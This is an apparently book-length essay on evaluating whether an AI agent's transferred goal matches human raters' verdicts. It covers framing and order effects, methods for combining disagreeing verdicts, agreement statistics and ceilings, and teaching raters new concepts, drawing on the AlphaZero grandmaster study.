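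According to *How Many of Us are There?* by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, over 80% of participants rejected the statement that a future person could be them without having any of their memories. Other participants imagined an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality, followed by a series of painful injections. They overwhelmingly agreed with the sentence "you will feel the pain". A goal that equates survival with keeping one's memories would match most participants' verdicts on the general statement but very few on the operation.

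Tierney, Nichols and colleagues conclude that people have two concepts of what makes someone the same person, one based on psychological traits and another closer to the survival of the body. If so, each wording brings out a different concept, and neither is biased. The goal that passengers arrive alive is then ambiguous until someone specifies which concept applies.

*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, a later retest, didn't find the contradiction. It used eight versions of the two stories and required a yes or a no. In some versions the operation failed. In the transplant story, for example, the person who woke up had none of the patient's memories. In every version, most participants still gave the answer that the researchers counted as survival. The researchers suggest that people will say someone has survived even if very little of that person continues. They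 had to discard 784 of 1,517 participants, most of them for failing questions about what they had just read, so testing such strange cases can take many extra participants even when the answers are consistent.

The wording may have contributed to that consistency. *One—But Not the Same* argues that using a single pronoun for a person through several stages of a story already describes one person who exists at every stage. The stories in the retest addressed the patient as "you" before and after the operation. The question was "will you feel the pain?" in stories with painful injections and "Do you survive the procedure?" in the others. When the operation failed, the versions with pain got more answers that counted as survival. The pain itself might explain this, but so might the question about it, which makes it easy to forget that someone else could be in that body.

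The researchers partly checked for this in a second experiment by giving whoever woke up a new name. Across the four versions with a new name, 62.5% of participants said that they were the person with that name. In one of the four, significantly fewer participants gave the survival answer than when the story said "you". *Folk concepts of person and identity*, a reply to Nichols and Bruno, shares their assumption that the names people use reveal their judgments about identity. On that assumption, a writer who calls the man in Leeds "Tom" has already judged that he is Tom before the raters give their verdicts.

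### Saving 200 people or losing 400

The stories about operations differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. A famous experiment by Tversky and Kahneman changed only how the outcomes were described. They asked students to imagine that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although its outcome was the same in both versions, with 200 people saved and 400 dead.

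Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The results, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, look much like those for the students, which suggests that expertise in philosophy does little to prevent these effects.

| Group | Chose the certain option: "saved" | Chose the certain option: "die" | Gap |
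|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Philosophers | 68% | 21% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 57% | 17% | 40 points |

*To save or lose?* (2022) found the effect in all 49 countries studied, using survey answers from 102,830 people. On average, the effect was about as large as if 65% of people chose the certain option under one wording and 35% under the other.

The two wordings may not mean exactly the same thing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". They would then be judging two different cases and could reasonably answer differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because the wording had less effect on participants' answers to a second problem with the opposite wording, though the words meant the same as before. The original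 problem also gives only the number saved or the number who die for the certain option, while it describes both possibilities for the risky one. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, DeKay (2026) tested 1,697 people with many combinations of descriptions. Such mismatches explained part of the effect, but it persisted among the 477 participants whose options were fully described.

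A tester can't rely on a complete description to remove a framing effect. Including both wordings in one description also may not give an answer halfway between the answers each gives alone. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a 2020 survey of 1,000 Americans in which some people read about lives saved, some about deaths and some about both. Those who read about both chose the certain option more often than either other group.

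### What raters saw before

Raters usually judge several cases in a row, and the earlier ones can change how they judge the later ones. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later work has confirmed this.

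The larger study with 497 philosophers repeated the test with versions of the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. In Drop, someone can stop it by opening a trapdoor under a person. Participants rated Switch and one of the other two on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the average rating moved from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2.

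Participants gave Drop and Switch the same rating 46% of the time when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first. A goal that treats the two acts alike would therefore match the ratings of a minority of participants in one order and a large majority in the other. This complicates the choice between goals, because candidate extensions often differ over whether to treat two cases alike.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to help people resist order and framing effects. They told half of the participants to think about variants of each case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the effects were no smaller. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on the problem were no less affected than the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases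 equally was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. This shift was larger than the one from 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers, but there were only 99 specialists and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

Asking raters for general principles may not avoid the effects of order and description. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The later study didn't reproduce this for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. But philosophers' opinion of another principle, about harming people face to face, did depend on whether they had seen Push or Drop.

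An introduction can have similar effects. Tierney and colleagues had 182 people read either that a person's core identity changes a great deal after college or that it hardly changes, and then imagine that they had cheated in an exam. Those who had read about change thought they deserved less punishment if they had cheated a year ago, but not if they had cheated a week ago. In another test, with 132 people, the same texts made no difference to how anxious they would be about a future root canal. So even if an introduction doesn't change one kind of verdict, a tester can't assume that it won't change others.

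### Seventy or forty

Suppose 70% of raters say "goal preserved" when they read the onlooker's account of Tom's journey, and 40% say so when they read about the atoms. A transferred goal that yields the verdict "preserved" then scores 70 with the first wording and 40 with the second, even though the tester has changed only the description of the journey.

More raters won't help. This table shows the 95% margins of error when a separate group of raters reads each wording.

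| Raters per wording | Onlooker's account | Account in atoms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 ± 9.0 | 40 ± 9.6 | 30 ± 13.1 |
| 1,000 | 70 ± 2.8 | 40 ± 3.0 | 30 ± 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 70 ± 0.9 | 40 ± 1.0 | 30 ± 1.3 |

With 10,000 raters, the tester knows both percentages almost exactly but still doesn't know which to use. A majority vote makes this worse because it turns 70% into "preserved" and 40% into "not preserved". The goal then counts as entirely right or entirely wrong on this case, depending on the description, and a larger group makes each of the two contradictory results more certain. The wording can also decide which of two goals wins, since a rival goal that implies "not preserved" would lose 30 to 70 on the onlooker's account and win 60 to 40 on the other.

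The 30-point gap doesn't determine how many raters the wording affects. If everyone who changes their verdict moves in the same direction, 30% of raters change. If 60% go from "preserved" to "not preserved" and another 30% go the opposite way, 90% change. Both possibilities produce scores of 70 and 40. Two wordings could even get the same score while every rater answered them differently, as long as equal numbers moved each way. Comparing separate groups can't show how many raters would change their verdict, so some raters have to judge both versions.

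### Do stranger cases make it worse?

People presumably depend more on the wording when they have less experience of the case. If so, framing effects would be worst for cases that come from a new world model. Gaines's survey offers some support. He asked about loosening restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the choice between lives and normal life was familiar, and the gap between the "saved" and "deaths" wordings was only about 5 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

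I don't think familiarity is the most likely explanation. Gaines compares his result with 11 other estimates from 2020, most of which showed a substantial effect, whether the question was about COVID-19 or an unnamed disease. In an earlier project, 36 teams repeated the original experiment and also found an effect, though it was only about 53% to 67% as large as Tversky and Kahneman's. Gaines also changed the wording. His "saved" version described saving 200 "of those 600 people", which made it easier to see that the rest would die. Respondents who knew somebody who had died of the disease showed a larger gap, of about 20 points, but there were too few of them to be sure.

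The trolley results don't fit the idea well either. Most of the philosophers (77%) said they knew these problems and the principle behind them, but order still affected their verdicts. Switch and Push are about equally far from everyday life, but order affected Switch much more. The brain operations are stranger than either, yet in every version of the retest a majority said the person survived. Perhaps wording matters most where people are torn, and only some strange cases leave them torn.

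None of these experiments varied how strange a case was while keeping the difference in wording the same. Williams's paper describes a series of six operations, each followed by torture, that would suit such an experiment. The first only gives A amnesia. Later ones change his character, add invented memories, and then replace these with memories that fit B's life. In the last, A and B each receive the other's memories. A tester could write every step in two ways, one using "you" and the other "the person in this body", and see whether the gap between the verdicts on the two versions grows along the series. Comparing only the first and last steps would take about 780 raters in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps, assuming answers near 50%.

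### Several wordings and several orders

One precaution is to write each case in several ways and give each rater one version at random. The writers shouldn't know which answer the transferred goal gives. Better still, a supporter of each rival goal could write a description, and raters would see only those that the other side accepts as accurate. This would rule out "a machine kills Tom", but might well leave both the onlooker's account and the account in terms of atoms.

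The order of the cases should also be random. Ten cases have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to test, but a tester can make sure that every case comes first for some raters. Other cases can't influence those first verdicts, so comparing them with later verdicts shows how large the order effects are. Randomising stops a tester from picking a convenient order, but it doesn't find the correct one. If half of the raters had seen Switch before Drop and half had seen it after, about 58% would have rated the two cases equally, which differs from the percentage for either order alone.

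To measure how many verdicts flip, the tester has to show some raters the same case twice in different words. Raters who recognise the case may repeat their answer to be consistent, or they may overcorrect. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, choices in the second problem were closer to an even split than in the first, whichever wording came second. A gap of a week or so between the two versions would probably help. So would a control group that reads the same wording both times, since some people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the wording. If 25% of verdicts flip with a new wording and 10% flip without one, the wording accounts for at most about 15 points of the reported instability, unless the two causes cancel out in some raters.

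With several sets of verdicts on each case, it is tempting to average them. In Tom's case this gives 55%, and the goal that answers "preserved" narrowly wins. But that assumes the two wordings are equally fair. If the onlooker's account gets a weight of w and the account in atoms gets the rest, the goal's score is

70w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 30w

The goal beats its rival only if w is more than one third. Someone who thought the onlooker's account hid the most important fact, that a machine took Tom's body apart, might well give that account less weight than this. The average is also easy to manipulate. Adding two paraphrases of the account in atoms, each of which also gets 40%, brings the average down to 47.5% and makes the rival win.

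Sometimes one wording of a case is clearly better than another. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Only 3% chose both the 25% chance of winning $1,000 and the sure loss. Yet that pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better than the most popular pair's 25% chance of winning $240 and 75% chance of losing $760. When another 86 people saw the two combinations worked out like this, all of them chose the better one. Averaging the 3% and the 100% would be a mistake, because the second wording shows people something they had missed and would want to know.

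That argument doesn't settle the disease problem, where "200 saved" and "400 die" each follow from the other. It probably doesn't settle Tom's case either. The onlooker's account leaves out what happened to Tom's body, and the account in terms of atoms leaves out the man in Leeds who asks for his luggage. A longer description could include both, but one would have to come first.

A tester can at least report the result for each wording instead of averaging them. Suppose there are 20 cases, and the majority verdict stays the same under every wording in 15 of them. If the transferred goal agrees with 12 of those 15, its score on the full set could be anything from 60% to 85%, depending on which wordings the tester uses for the other five. Its score on the 15 alone is 80% under every wording, but leaving out the other five may remove the only cases on which the rival goals disagree.

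## Turning disagreeing verdicts into a score

Suppose 100 people read the same account of Tom's journey, and 60 say he arrived alive while 40 say he didn't. A tester could record this as "alive", as 60% "alive", or as no verdict. The choice can change which transferred goal looks best, and it should depend partly on why the two groups disagree.

### Why raters disagree

Some raters may have been careless. Others may not know a relevant fact, such as that the machine in London takes Tom's body apart. Raters who know all the facts may still value different things, such as the survival of Tom's memories or of his body. Or the case may be indeterminate, so that raters who have to answer yes or no do so without much conviction.

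A tester can ask the same people again after a few weeks, ask for their reasons, or let them reply that there is no answer. The table gives the expected results.

| Cause of the split | Same question again | Reasons | "No answer" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Verdicts often change | Raters disown their own verdict | Little difference |
| Missing information | Guesses change, false beliefs don't | Raters get a fact wrong or leave it out | Some who know they lack a fact choose it |
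| Different values | Verdicts stay the same | Raters agree on the facts but stress different ones | Few choose it |
| Indeterminate case | Verdicts often change | Raters accept the reasons for both sides | Many choose it |

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed data in which four annotators read each of 500 pairs of sentences. The annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. Two months later they judged all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written which. An annotator who rejects their own earlier answer probably made a mistake, while one who still defends an unpopular answer more likely understands the sentences differently.

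Departures from the consensus clustered on particular sentence pairs, while answers that annotators later rejected themselves clustered in particular annotators. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the standard deviation on the model's scale was 0.74 between sentence pairs and 0.30 between annotators. When they counted only the answers that annotators later rejected, it was 0.05 between pairs and 1.19 between annotators. A tester who attributes every minority verdict to carelessness will therefore often blame a rater for a difficult case. The odds of departing from the consensus were also nine times higher on ambiguous pairs, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers used the annotations themselves to decide which pairs were ambiguous.

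Forcing people to choose hides another difference. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare forced choices with a question that lets raters select every answer they find reasonable. If nobody makes a slip, the share who say yes when they have to choose is

P(yes) = θ_yes + f × θ_both

where θ_yes is the share who accept only yes, θ_both is the share who accept either answer, and f is the fraction of this last group who pick yes. A result of 60% could come from 60 people who accept only yes and 40 who accept only no. It could also come from 100 people who find both answers reasonable, 60 of whom happen to pick yes. Letting people select both would tell these apart at once, and so would a "maybe" option, provided that raters know they should use it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

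People may not use such an option much. In a study by Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026), two annotators checked 137 tasks written to test AI assistants and could answer "Cannot tell" when asked whether the reference solution was right. On the 32 airline tasks they disagreed six times, but only one of their 64 answers was "Cannot tell". A rater might also choose that answer either because they lack a fact or because they think no fact could settle the matter. A test of a transferred goal should therefore offer "I don't know" and "there is no answer" as separate options.

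### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even when one rater is almost useless, as an example from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues' *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) shows. They studied whether language models represent the next step of a programming task before carrying it out. They turned a model's internal activity into short descriptions and had another AI model judge whether each one matched the code that followed. As a check, 12 people and a further AI model, GPT-5, judged 130 of the descriptions.

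| | GPT-5: match | GPT-5: no match |
|---|---|---|
| Person: match | 121 | 1 |
| Person: no match | 7 | 1 |

GPT-5 agreed with the people on 122 of the 130 descriptions, or 93.8%. But it rejected only one of the eight descriptions that people rejected. A program that always answered "match" would also have agreed with people on 122.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

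κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall mix of answers but gave them out at random. People answered "match" 93.85% of the time and GPT-5 did so 98.46% of the time, so p_e is 0.9385 × 0.9846 + 0.0615 × 0.0154, or 0.9250. Kappa is then 0.0135 / 0.0750 = 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The program that always answers "match" gets exactly 0. The AI judge that the researchers relied on, a version of Claude, agreed with people on 125 descriptions, only three more than GPT-5, but its kappa was 0.69 because it rejected six of the eight descriptions that people rejected.

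Kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number, and with raters who each judge only some of the cases, which suits a long test. It compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is how often two verdicts on the same case differ, and D_e is how often two verdicts drawn at random from all the verdicts would differ. For people and GPT-5, alpha is 0.17, close to kappa. Alpha falls below zero when raters disagree more than chance would predict. Klaus Krippendorff proposed the common convention of treating data with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable.

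When one verdict is rare, these statistics depend on very few cases. If GPT-5 had rejected two more of the eight descriptions that people rejected, kappa would have risen from 0.18 to 0.48. For this reason some researchers, including Ping and colleagues, prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses a different estimate of chance and is designed for data in which raters nearly always agree. AC1 is 0.93 for people and GPT-5, but it would also be 0.93 for people and the program that always answers "match". It is safest to publish the four counts, so that readers can see that GPT-5 missed seven of the eight rejections.

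### Agreement falls as questions need more interpretation

Raters usually agree more about what happened than about how to interpret it. In *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second person checked 1,000 verdicts on whether a simulated robot had completed a household task, such as putting a mug under a coffee dispenser. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) had two people classify 117 recordings of a robot given a changed instruction or scene. Ping and colleagues asked their annotators whether a solution was right and whether a real customer would plausibly make the request. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) used people's answers to five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts from the time of a German state election.

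| Question | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot complete the household task? | 95.4% | – |
| Did the robot repeat a familiar routine or do what the change required? | 90.6% | κ = 0.78 |
| Which of seven labels fits what it did? | 73.5% | κ = 0.61 |
| Is the solution to the airline task right? | 81.2% | AC1 = 0.79 |
| Would a real airline customer ask for this? | 59.4% | AC1 = 0.40 |
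| Is the post political? | – | α = 0.81 |
| Is the post intolerant? | – | α = 0.48 |
| Does the post encourage thoughtful reflection? | – | α = 0.38 |

Rows are comparable only within the same study, because the raters, cases and statistics differ between studies. The robot recordings are also imperfect evidence about interpretation, because seven labels give people more ways to disagree than two do, whatever the question. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) similarly suggests that its own raters differed because people judging a generated image had a clear target to compare it with, while people judging an invented acronym had to say how funny they found it.

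The figures for realism are worse than they look. The two annotators called airline requests "contrived" 13 times in total and disagreed on 13 of the 32 requests, so they never agreed that a request was contrived. AC1 is still 0.40, whereas kappa would be zero or negative. On a third set of tasks, for a voice assistant in a car, the annotators agreed 100% of the time on realism and 96.2% on correctness. Neither called any of those requests contrived, so their perfect agreement on realism doesn't show whether they would have recognised the same contrived requests if there had been any.

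A tester could raise agreement among raters by asking only about observable outcomes, such as how many heads and legs came into the room with the conjoined twins. But the building agent has to count people, and the held-out cases need to test whether it still counts them correctly.

### Four ways to combine verdicts

The simplest rule is a majority vote. It gives one clear verdict per case, but treats a 51–49 split like a unanimous one. It is also unreliable on close cases when there are few raters. If a large population is split 60–40, a panel of five will side with the minority about 32% of the time.

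Dawid and Skene proposed a more elaborate method in 1979, which gives more weight to more reliable raters even when nobody knows in advance who they are. A program starts with a rough guess at the true verdicts, such as the majority's, and estimates each rater's error rates from it. It then uses these error rates to weight the votes and make a better guess, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. If the good rater says "alive" and the others say "dead", and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "alive" are 19 to 2.25, a probability of 89%.

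This works well if the case has a true answer and raters make independent mistakes. It can give very misleading results if raters value different things. Suppose raters are unanimous on 60 of 100 cases and split 60–40 on the rest, with the same people always in the minority because they have a different concept of survival. Starting from the majority's verdicts, the program counts the minority as wrong on 40 cases and the majority as wrong on none. It therefore gives the minority's votes less weight and assigns the majority's answers a probability close to 1. The probability rises without any new evidence, because the program assumes that each case has one right answer.

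*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes finding a hidden true answer from matching the whole distribution of human verdicts. A common measure of how well a prediction matches that distribution is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of yes answers, with 0 as the best result. Ruiz and colleagues use majority verdicts for questions with an alpha of at least 0.667, and the Brier score and a related measure for the others. This changed how some AI models compared. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 did equally well at recognising political posts, but on intolerant posts the medium-sized model had a Brier score of 0.17 and the largest had 0.31.

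Matching the distribution is harder to justify for an agent's goal than for a model that predicts opinions. On a case that splits 60–40, always giving the majority's answer has a Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, where lower is better. Tossing a fair coin amounts to predicting 50% and scores 0.01. But few people would want an agent to toss a coin over whether a passenger is alive. A transferred goal can produce intermediate values, as de Blanc's did when it split the middle of the corridor between two old cells. But if 60% of raters think that Tom survived, it doesn't follow that his arrival is worth 60% of an ordinary one.

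The remaining option is to decide openly whose verdicts count. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the people building a system specify the makeup of a jury. They might, for instance, draw half its members from the group that a decision affects most. A model trained on individual raters' past answers predicts what each juror would say, and the jury's combined answer becomes the output. The makeup of the jury can reverse the verdict. If 80% of regular passengers say that Tom arrived alive and 40% of other people do, an evenly mixed jury will tend to say yes and a jury without passengers will tend to say no. Someone testing a transferred goal can also use a jury, but should be wary of predicting the jurors' answers, because a prediction about a strange new case is an extrapolation, like Armstrong's idealised feedback.

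The choice among these rules depends on whether the verdicts are evidence of a fact or decisions. A reliability model makes sense for evidence, but a rater's record of agreeing with others has little bearing on whose decisions should count.

### Disagreement as information

All of these methods except distribution matching produce a single verdict, and many researchers now think this discards too much information. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement between annotators often reflects a real feature of what they are judging. Plank (2022) introduced the current term, "human label variation", to distinguish it from error. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) explains that when people judge how two sentences relate, variation often comes from ambiguity, uncertainty or a second reasonable reading, none of which a majority vote records. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes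 alternatives that keep more information, such as recording the share of people who gave each answer, their confidence or their second choice.

The practical evidence comes mostly from tests of AI judges. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate whether online comments were toxic, then chose the best model in two ways. The judge chosen by standard validation, which assumes one correct rating per comment, performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for comments with several reasonable ratings. This happened partly because people and AI models resolve the same ambiguity differently when they have to pick one answer. A transferred goal could likewise score below a worse one if it resolved ambiguous cases differently from the raters.

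Some disagreement is still error. The annotators in the sentence study took back some of their answers, and a score that weighted every verdict equally would include those mistakes. It makes sense to ask people again first, to catch slips, and then treat the remaining disagreement as information.

### The pooled score in a test of 100 cases

Suppose a tester has 100 held-out cases and a large pool of raters. The raters are unanimous on 60 cases and split 60–40 on the other 40. The tester scores each transferred goal by how often its verdict matches that of a randomly drawn rater on a randomly drawn case.

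A goal that gets all 60 unanimous cases right and always matches the majority on the 40 split cases agrees with 60% of raters on the split cases, so it scores 60 + 40 × 0.6 = 84%. If a coin toss decided its answers on the split cases, it would score 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80%. If it always matched the minority on them, it would score 60 + 40 × 0.4 = 76%.

No goal could agree with individual raters more than 84% of the time, because any single answer to a split case contradicts at least 40% of the raters. This limit, called the agreement ceiling, is the share of raters who gave the most popular answer to each case, averaged over the cases. A reader who didn't know the ceiling might think that a goal scoring 84% had made 16 mistakes.

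Many studies use the agreement between two raters as a benchmark, but this is different from the ceiling. Two randomly drawn raters agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time on a split case and 80.8% of the time across all 100 cases. The coin-tossing goal, at 80%, therefore comes within a point of "human-level" agreement. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues note that their automatic evaluator agreed with the main annotator on 96.83% of recordings, while the two human annotators agreed on 95.4%. This doesn't mean the evaluator is a better judge than a person, because an evaluator that matched the annotators wherever they agreed and sided with either one on the other 4.6% of recordings would agree with each of them 97.7% of the time on average.

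The three scores are close together even though the goals give quite different answers to 40 cases. Worse, a fourth goal that sides with the majority on every split case but gets eight of the unanimous ones wrong would score 52 + 24 = 76%, the same as the goal that sides with the minority. The score therefore doesn't distinguish between taking a position that two raters in five share and giving eight answers that every rater rejects.

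The no-overlap rule makes this kind of mistake with the conjoined twins. So besides separating unanimous cases from split ones, the tester should record where the rival goals lead to different answers, since only those cases can help to choose between the goals.

| Goal | 52 unanimous, goals agree | 8 unanimous, goals differ | 40 split | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the majority | 100% | 100% | 60% | 84% |
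| Tosses a coin on split cases | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Sides with the minority on split cases | 100% | 100% | 40% | 76% |
| Majority on split cases, wrong on eight | 100% | 0% | 60% | 76% |
| Agreement ceiling | 100% | 100% | 60% | 84% |

More than half of every pooled score comes from the 52 cases in the first column, which don't help show which goal is better. The fourth goal's failure is obvious in the second column but can't be seen in the last. A statistic such as alpha wouldn't reveal it either, because alpha measures agreement among the raters, not the quality of the goals. Alpha also depends on how common each verdict is overall, even when the raters disagree just as much. For these 100 cases, it would be 0.62 if the two verdicts were equally common overall, and 0.29 if the more popular verdict were the same one in every case.

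### How sure the tester can be

Each group has fewer cases than the whole test, so the group's score is less certain. If one rater judges each of the 40 split cases, the majority goal's 60% has a 95% margin of error of 15 points, so the tester can't distinguish it from the goal that sides with the minority. With 25 raters per case, the margin is 3 points.

That calculation assumes raters answer independently. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* points out that a large panel of AI judges can count for only a few independent votes if their errors are correlated. By the standard formula, which also applies to people, n raters whose answers to a case have a correlation of ρ count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. If one misleading word in each description produced a correlation of 0.1, 25 raters would count as about 7 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 3 points to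 nearly 6.

Adding raters makes the verdicts on these 40 cases more precise but doesn't add cases. If a goal matches the majority on 30 of the 40, the best estimate of its agreement rate on new cases of the same kind is 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 points however many people judged each case. A goal that gets all 60 unanimous cases right could still fail on up to 5% of similar cases.

Small panels also inflate the ceiling. When opinion is really split 60–40, the larger side in a panel of five makes up 70% of it on average, because chance sometimes produces a lopsided panel. About one in eleven of these split cases would look unanimous. Five raters per case would therefore raise the apparent ceiling for the whole test from 84% to 88%, and even the best possible goal would seem to fall short. To avoid this, the tester can use one panel to find the popular answer to each case and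 a fresh panel to measure how popular it is. With five people in the first panel, this method gives an average of 54% for the split cases, which is too low because the first panel sometimes picks the wrong side, so the true figure of 60% lies between the two estimates.

A check that takes less work is to remove one vote at a time. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which compares how people judge texts and images, did this with five votes per item and found that its main results held. It also recalculated them without the votes of researchers who had served as annotators. The same precaution makes sense for anyone who designs a transferred goal and then helps to judge it. Removing one vote can still change the result for a single case, since a three-to-two verdict becomes a tie if any one of the three drops out.

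### When raters or goals give no answer

Suppose the tester repeats the test and lets raters say there is no answer. On 25 of the 40 split cases, hardly anyone does, and the split remains 60–40. On the other 15, 70% of raters say there is no answer, 18% choose the side that was more popular before, and 12% choose the other.

If the tester throws away the "no answer" replies, the 15 cases go back to 60–40 and every goal gets its old score. That would discard the second round's most useful result, that most people don't think these cases have an answer. It is better to count "no answer" as a verdict that a goal can also produce.

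| Goal | 60 unanimous | 25 split | 15 mostly "no answer" | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's side, always answers | 100% | 60% | 18% | 77.7% |
| Majority's side, abstains on the 15 | 100% | 60% | 70% | 85.5% |
| Abstains on all 40 | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70.5% |
| Agreement ceiling | 100% | 60% | 70% | 85.5% |

Abstaining now raises a goal's score where raters abstain, and lowers it somewhat where they hold firm but opposing views. If the tester instead left out every case on which a goal abstained, the goal that abstains on all 40 would score 100% by answering only the easy ones. The tester should report any such score with the number of cases answered, here 60 out of 100.

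Whether an agent should be allowed to abstain depends on its job. An agent that books journeys can wait to sell Tom a ticket until somebody decides whether the machine counts as transport, but the agent that runs the building has to count the twins as soon as they reach the door.

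## Teaching and assisting raters before they judge

When raters guess about a strange case or say they can't judge it, the tester can teach them what they are missing and ask again. For the mirrored dog, a short lesson on left-handed and right-handed molecules might be enough. In other cases, raters may need to learn a concept that so far exists only in the agent's new model, or may need an assistant that does part of the reasoning. Researchers have tried both kinds of help on questions with known answers, where they could check whether people's judgments improved.

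### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its network for ideas that human players lack. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles.

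They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many ways the game could continue. The researchers compared the continuation it ranked highest with ones it ranked lower, and looked for the simplest v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred continuation and z⁻ is its activity in a rejected one. The products measure how strongly the concept is present in each, so a concept found this way is something that AlphaZero's chosen plans have more of.

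Few of these directions were suitable for teaching. Schut and colleagues first tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using chess positions that illustrated it, and this stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts weren't clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

The grandmasters received examples of the concepts without names or explanations. Each solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

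| Grandmaster | Solved before the lessons | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, which made it worth giving up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied that concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

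After the lessons, results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than the reported error suggests. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have encouraged the players to look for odd moves in general, without teaching them the particular concepts.

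Even a larger study of this kind would not settle whether teaching helps raters judge a transferred goal. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it, so the scores measure how closely the grandmasters came to match AlphaZero's choices. That standard is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero wins and a grandmaster who doubts an idea can try it in a game. The players also knew that the aim was checkmate and needed help only with how to get there. Raters who learn an agent's new concept of a person have no such way to test it, and they must also judge whether the concept suits the goal.

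### New words for a machine's concepts

Grandmasters can learn from examples alone because they already know so much chess. Been Kim, who worked on that study, also co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which proposes a more general approach. It argues that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that we need new words for the concepts only one side has.

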